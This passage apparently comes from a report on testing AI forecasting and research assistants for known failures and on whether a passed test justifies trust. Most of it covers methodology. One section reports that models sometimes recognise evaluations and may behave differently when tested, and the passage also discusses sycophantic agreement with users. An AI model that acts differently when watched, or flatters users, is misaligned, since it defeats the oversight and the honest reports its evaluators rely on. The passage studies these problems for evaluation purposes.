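The example schedule below is based on these waiting times and costs. It assumes that the model's stated cutoff is four months before its release, and that the developer has prepared the test items and can still run the old model.

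| Day | Work | Failure mode tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fix the harness; run coherence, paraphrase and anchoring checks on undecided questions; enter the model in the next live round | Dependence on framing |
| 2 | Compare forecasts with and without the user's opinion; offer both baseless objections and sound corrections | Agreement with the user |
| 2–4 | Request 100 referenced reports from each model; check the references by program, then by hand | Fabricated and unsupported citations |
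| 3 | Add, remove and redate news articles in fixed sets of documents | Overreaction to news, in part |
| 4 | Run recall probes and fake date tests; remove questions that the model may have seen | None; this prepares the next step |
| 5–6 | Pastcast up to 600 of the newest questions with both models | Overconfidence, provisionally |
| 7 | Repeat any failed test on unused items | As needed |

Hand-checking may be the slowest part of the citation test. If the program cannot find 100 of a model's references and each takes ten minutes to look up, checking them all would take one person about two working days. The pastcasting run would cost about $2,400, at $3 per forecast for the new model and $1 for the old one.

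This schedule leaves overconfidence untested. The pastcasting run can reveal a serious problem, but it can't rule overconfidence out, because any leaked outcomes would make the model's confident forecasts come true more often. If the cutoff were as close to the release as Opus 5.5's, there might be no suitable questions. A small set of questions also has limited value. On FABench, Opus 5.5's expected calibration error was 0.110 and GPT-6 Astra's was 0.058, which is no more than chance would typically produce with so few questions. The first live results would arrive in about the third week, and the developer would need several rounds to collect enough of them.

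The paired articles only partly test for overreaction to news, because they can't replace repeated live forecasts of the same events. Until enough of those forecasts have resolved, the developer could keep the old model for probabilities and use the new one for referenced reports, if it has passed the citation and user-opinion tests.

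## Whether passing known-failure tests justifies trust

Suppose that a new model passes every test in the first-week schedule, and that a ministry wants to use it for an analysis that will shape a policy. The argument for trusting it has five premises:

1. New models fail in the same ways as earlier ones.
2. Each probe measures its target failure, and not something easier to avoid.
3. The catalogue covers the failures that matter for the ministry's work.
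4. The tests stay informative after developers and models have learned about them.
5. A model that behaves well in the tests also behaves well in use.

The argument needs all five, so strong evidence for one premise can't make up for weak evidence for another.

### Failures that several models share

Earlier results partly support the first premise. All ten systems that Rao and colleagues compared cited invented web addresses, and Fei and colleagues saw the same failure patterns in all eight of their model-harness combinations. Spiro (2026) goes further in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, arguing that leading models make the same errors on the same questions and that these errors resemble people's.

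Spiro concludes that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro are in effect "a single oracle with noise". Each model answered 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus that resolved between 2019 and 2025. It saw the question and its background, and gave a single probability without searching. A model's error on a question is its forecast minus the outcome, coded 0 or 1. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. The average was 0.78 after Spiro removed 154 questions that the models might have remembered.

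The correlation is much weaker evidence of shared bias than it looks, because each model's error is its forecast minus the same outcome. When an event happens, every model's error is zero or negative, and when it doesn't, every error is zero or positive. Even programs with no shared bias, each picking a probability at random between 0 and 100%, would have strongly correlated errors. On questions that resolve as "yes" half the time, the outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and the random forecasts a variance of 0.083, so the correlation between two programs' errors is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.083), or 0.75. A fairer test would compare the models' forecasts separately among events that happened and events that did not.

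The models' average errors are better evidence of a shared bias. GPT-4o put the chance of "yes" too high by 12 percentage points on average, Claude by 7 and Gemini by 14. But this bias doesn't seem to be a permanent feature of language models, since Claude Opus 4.6 tended towards "no".

On questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release, the models' average errors on five topics had a correlation of 0.87 with the Metaculus community's (p = 0.053). For example, both were about 25 points too high on technology, though that topic had only 16 questions. Spiro suggests that the models learned human biases from human writing. This is plausible, but five topics are very few, and measuring both sets of errors against the same outcomes again pushes the correlation up. On 60 later questions the correlation was −0.28, a change that could easily be due to chance.

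Some catalogue entries come from only one model, such as the five categories of reasoning error in the BTF-2 audit, which all come from Opus 4.6. Potash (2026) tested seven current models in *Latent Coherence* and found that even a common error can differ in direction between models. Suppose a model thinks that a news source has a 50% chance of being careful, and that the source's claim is 90% likely to be true if the source is careful and 50% likely if it is not. The model should then give the claim a probability of 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%. Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate call, then compared the model's direct answer for the claim with the probability implied by its other answers.

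Four of the seven models gave contradictory answers that persisted when Potash reworded the questions, although GPT-6.1 Sol's contradictions were small. Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro gave direct answers that were too high on average relative to their other answers, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's were too low. A probe that catches only answers that are too high would miss Gemini's error, so probes should count deviations in both directions.

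The first premise is therefore reasonable for broad types of error and weaker for specific ones. Testing for an error that a new model doesn't make does little harm beyond wasting some money. An error that only the new model makes is more serious, because no existing probe tests for it.

### Probes that measure something easier

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found widespread gaps in their construct validity. Validity is easier to achieve in tests for known failures, since they target something narrower than "reasoning" or "intelligence", but even these tests can measure the wrong thing.

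In Potash's experiment, a developer who ran only simple checks, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 100%, would have reported that the models were coherent. The models passed these checks almost everywhere. When the prompt stated every number they needed, the average gap between the two answers was also small, at most 0.055 in log-odds. But when the prompt described the evidence in words and the claim had several linked parts, the gap rose to 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. A gap of 0.64 is the difference between 70% and about 82%.

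Short, tidy prompts can also hide failures. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models for the probabilities of related events constructed from stock-return data. They measured incoherence by the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against those probabilities. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase this profit by an order of magnitude. A forecaster with search reads dozens of pages, many of them irrelevant, so a test that asks a bare question may greatly understate its incoherence.

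Long tasks also offer more opportunities for error. If a model makes a certain mistake in 1% of short probes, and a research task contains 100 steps of similar difficulty, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, if the steps are independent. Some failures can't appear in a short probe. In Fei and colleagues' study, most agents failed to correct a flaw that their own review had found, which can happen only in a task long enough to include a review.

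Flawed scoring can make a test misleading even when the task is sound. Xu and Gao examined Aegis, a benchmark that tests whether a model can identify which agents were at fault in a multi-agent conversation. On a measure that gives partial credit, a program that blamed every agent scored 49.2%, close to GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When only exactly correct answers counted, the program scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 20.7%.

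A judging model adds its own biases to the score. If it gives too much weight to confident official statements, it won't mark down a report that makes the same mistake. The developer can reduce this risk by having people label a sample and preferring scores that need little judgement. It is much easier to check whether a reference exists, or whether a forecast moves when the user's opinion changes, than to judge whether an analysis is shallow.

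Finally, the model may run in a different harness from the one in the test. Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026), in *Programming Prescience*, interviewed 15 builders of prize-winning forecasting bots. One builder's code for filling in the prompt sometimes replaced part of the template with the wrong text. The model still produced forecasts, and the fault wasn't obvious from them. When the same builder changed a prompt for combining several forecasts, the model began making a new forecast without the research, which was much worse than the forecasts it should have combined. In both cases, the underlying model could have passed every probe. The reply to this objection is to test the whole system that the ministry will use, and to repeat the tests after any change.

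### Failures that nobody has recorded

A catalogue lists only the failures people have noticed so far. DEFT, the taxonomy for research assistants, needed no new categories when applied to 36 cases from two other assistants. But even if 8% of such cases needed a new category, a sample of 36 would contain none of them about 5% of the time. The two assistants also dated from the same period, so testing them could not reveal failures that arise only in later models.

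A developer can estimate how much a catalogue is missing by having people read a sample of the new model's ordinary work without consulting a list of known errors. Suppose they record 200 failures, and 12 are of kinds that appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate, which biologists use to judge how many species they have yet to find, puts the share of future failures that will be of an unseen kind at about 12/200, or 6%. This estimate is reliable only if future work resembles the sample, and it doesn't measure how serious the unseen failures will be.

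Many existing tests also don't measure how serious an error is. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) criticises benchmarks that mark answers only as right or wrong, because the size of an error matters greatly in use. It suggests that not measuring catastrophic errors may help explain why models do well on benchmarks and less well in companies. With right-or-wrong marking, two assistants that each fail 1% of a probe's items get the same score, even if one rounds a budget figure badly and the other leaves out the law that makes a policy illegal.

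Forecasting scores have a similar weakness with rare events. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* with 50 questions about events that have a 50% chance and 50 about events that have a 5% chance. Always giving the correct long-run frequency yields an average Brier score of 0.25 on the first group and 0.0475 on the second. A forecaster that answers every rare-event question perfectly but stays at 0.25 on the others scores about 0.125 overall. One that stays at 0.0475 on the rare events but improves to 0.15 on the others scores about 0.10, which is better. Yet a government may care far more about the rare events if they include wars and pandemics.

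The questions also cover a narrow range of subjects. In an early ForecastBench question set, about half of the 6,402 questions came from ACLED, a database of armed conflict, and followed a few templates, such as whether violence in a region would increase. Questions from Polymarket were disproportionately about cryptocurrency and sport. A model's success on these questions is weak evidence that it can assess a pension reform.

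Policy questions also tend to have longer horizons, and many are conditional. If a ministry asks for a forecast of what a carbon tax would do to emissions by 2040, it can't wait until then to check the forecast, and if it never introduces the tax, the forecast can't be checked at all. Short-range results may not carry over to longer horizons, since Merrill and colleagues found that more capable models forecast measles better two weeks ahead but worse 20 weeks ahead.

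Consistency checks can partly test forecasters before outcomes are known. Paleka and colleagues generated 900 questions that resolve in 2028 and built 3,000 consistency checks from them. Finding contradictions between long-range forecasts is useful before the questions resolve, although consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

### Training to the test and recognising it

Once developers know the tests, they can improve the scores without removing the failures. This can happen without dishonesty, because published test items end up in training data, and a team that tries many changes and keeps those that raise a score will gradually fit its model to that score. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) attributes benchmark scores to a mixture of memorised material, real generalisation and reliance on surface patterns. It recommends using unpublished test items and checking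 whether rewording them changes the result.

Keeping the items secret may not be enough. Xu and Gao trained two small models to find the step where an agent went wrong, using runs in which other researchers had planted an error. On tasks absent from their training data, the trained models found the error at least 99.7% of the time, 41 percentage points more often than GPT-4.1. But the agent's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step, a side effect of planting the error, and the trained models had learned to rely on this. When Xu and Gao filled in plausible reasoning for the later steps, the trained models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points, whereas models without this training lost at most 9.

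New items made in the same way would have had the same flaw, so they would not have exposed the problem. A developer therefore has to replace the items and also vary how they are made, for example by having different people or programs write them.

A good score is also weaker evidence when the model was trained on the metric. Yuan and colleagues trained their model to reconcile related forecasts by penalising inaccuracy, contradictions and large departures from the original forecasts about equally. Accuracy improved, but the training rewarded consistency directly, so a low rate of contradictions is a less reliable sign of accuracy than it was before training.

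Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside evaluators reported that leading models sometimes recognised that they were being evaluated, and in some cases wrote this in their reasoning. Recognition matters most for failures a model can avoid, such as giving in to a user or citing a page it has not opened. It should matter less for failures of ability, since recognising a forecasting test doesn't help a model work out how likely an election result is.

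A little evidence on sycophancy is reassuring. The models that Shapira and colleagues tested followed the user about as often when told that only an independent grader would read the answer. But the experiment varied what the models were told about their reader and did not compare a test with real use. A developer could make that comparison by mixing probes written like real requests into ordinary work, then checking whether the model fails on them as often as it does in work that people have reviewed.

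Freshly generated items are the best general defence against memorisation. Andrews and Sarkar's method can produce new sets of events from market data, and Lee and colleagues can create new strategy games for every model. Generating questions about real events is harder. Paleka and colleagues estimate in *Pitfalls* that more than 90% of one set of questions generated from news articles were too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand. One was whether a body would be found in a rubbish bin on a particular block in Detroit.

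### Whether probe scores predict later accuracy

Patel (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, argues that developers should judge a test by its predictive validity, meaning how well a system's rank on the test predicts its rank in new conditions. Patel cites competitions in which rankings changed between the public and hidden parts of the test, but proposes a pilot study to measure predictive validity and reports no results for it. Few studies seem to compare results on a test for a known failure with later performance. The closest ones concern coherence and simulated forecasting.

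| Study | Test score | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paleka and colleagues | Ten coherence checks combined, betting-profit measure | Brier score on platform questions; on news questions | 0.62; 0.49 |
| Paleka and colleagues | The same checks, statistical measure | The same | 0.85; 0.66 |
| Paleka and colleagues | Errors on a general-knowledge exam | The same | 0.55; 0.38 |
| Lee and colleagues | Brier score in a strategy game | Brier score on ForecastBench's data questions | 0.63 |
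| Potash | Gap between a direct answer and the one implied by its parts | Error in the direct answer, within one model | 0.40 to 0.62 |

The statistical measure in the second row is how many standard deviations a set of forecasts lies from what a consistent but slightly noisy forecaster would give. Coherence predicted accuracy better than the general-knowledge exam did on this measure, but only slightly better on the betting measure. Paleka and colleagues tested few forecasters, and several were the same model with a different prompt. They left out forecasters that did worse than always answering 0.5, to avoid making the relationship look stronger than it was.

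The figure for the strategy game is the strongest that Lee and colleagues report for any forecast horizon, and the correlation across all horizons was lower. At that horizon, the game score correlated just as strongly with Epoch AI's index of general capability. A developer may therefore learn little about forecasting from the game beyond the fact that better models tend to do better at most things. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) makes a similar point about benchmarks in general, that their scores are not independent, so it may be possible to predict some from others. To be worth running, a probe should predict the failure it targets better than a model's overall capability does, and none of these correlations establishes that.

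Part of Potash's result follows from arithmetic, because if two answers that should agree are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. The questions also had probabilities that could be calculated from the material supplied, so they resemble puzzles more than forecasts of world events.

Even within one benchmark, a correction fitted to older questions can worsen forecasts on newer ones. Wang used ForecastBench questions from 2024 to recalibrate one forecasting method separately for each question source. The correction worsened the method's Brier score from 0.185 to 0.200 on questions from October 2025.

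A direct study would run the probes on each new model at release, have people count the same failures in its real reports some months later, and measure how well the two correlate. If the true correlation were 0.5, the researchers would need about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting it. They would probably need more, because successive models from one company are not independent. No single developer releases that many in a year, but several could pool their results.

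### What a fail and a pass are worth

The objections to premises 3, 4 and 5 weaken the evidence from a pass much more than the evidence from a fail. Contamination, training to the test and test recognition usually help a model pass, so a model that fails despite them probably has the fault. A fail can still mislead if the probe is badly designed, the result is due to chance, or the failure almost never arises in the intended use, but developers can check for all three.

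Some invented numbers show the size of the difference. Suppose that 30% of new models are unfit for a certain use. Let *c* be the share of unfit models whose flaw is in the catalogue, *d* the chance that the tests detect such a flaw, and *f* the chance that a fit model fails by mistake. Then:

odds of being unfit after a fail = odds before × cd/f

odds of being unfit after a pass = odds before × (1 − cd)/(1 − f)

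Suppose 60% of unfit models have a flaw in the catalogue (*c*), the tests catch 80% of those models (*d*), and 5% of fit models fail by mistake (*f*). If a model has a 30% chance of being unfit before testing, a fail raises that chance to 80%, while a pass lowers it only to 19%. If the tests detected every flaw in the catalogue, a pass would lower it to 15%, because 40% of unfit models would still have a flaw that nobody had thought to test for. If the catalogue instead covered 90% of unfit models and the tests still caught 80% of those, a pass would lower it to 11%.

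The real values of *c* and *d* are unknown, and *c* probably varies with the use. It may be fairly high for referenced summaries of published research, where people have examined many reports, and low for advice on a policy that no country has tried. A pass removes the listed reasons for distrust, to the extent that the probes work, but it doesn't give a positive reason to believe that the model understands the ministry's problem.

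### Expert review, live records and checks on each output

An expert who reads a model's work can notice a failure that no catalogue lists, and most catalogue entries began this way. But reading is slow, and errors are easy to miss. Dhawka and colleagues found that builders usually evaluated their bots by reviewing outputs. One pair spent about half of their development time on logs, and another builder's bot produced 10 megabytes of logs for a single forecast. After the early stages, several builders looked closely only at surprising forecasts, which catches absurd numbers but misses errors that lead to plausible ones, such as those caused by the broken prompt.

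Experts may also lose their independence if they consult the same models. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The community's forecasts moved toward the models' forecasts, but no more than the eventual outcomes could explain. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it doesn't rule out an influence. A ministry that wants an independent check should ask its experts for their views before they see the model's.

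A live track record measures forecasting directly. It reflects every kind of failure, recorded or not, and a model can't have memorised the answers. But it takes months to build and mostly covers short-range questions. It can also be misleading when many questions depend on one event. In *Pitfalls*, Paleka and colleagues give the example of questions about American policy that all depend on who wins a presidential election.

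Suppose two parties each have an even chance of winning an election, and 100 such events will all happen if the first party wins and none will happen if the second does. An honest forecaster gives each event 50% and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster that bets on the first party and gives each event 90% scores 0.01 half the time and 0.81 the other half. Its average of 0.41 is much worse, yet it has an even chance of beating the honest forecaster by a wide margin. When many models compete, the leader may be ahead because of a bet like this, so Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods with different starting dates.

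Checking each output tests the work the ministry will use, so it doesn't require predicting how the model will behave. Programs can look up references, and people can compare the most important claims with their sources. Potash's method extends this checking to unresolved forecasts. When there are two possible explanations for the evidence, it requires asking the model five separate questions. The average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large for answers that clearly contradicted the model's other answers as for answers that agreed closely with them.

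Such a contradiction is a good reason to re-examine a forecast, but it doesn't show which number to trust. When Gemini's answers contradicted each other, the answer implied by the parts was closer to the truth 64% of the time. For Haiku and DeepSeek, the direct answer had the smaller error on average. These checks also don't show what a report leaves out. To find omissions, the ministry needs a reader who knows the subject, or a second search that starts from the opposite view.
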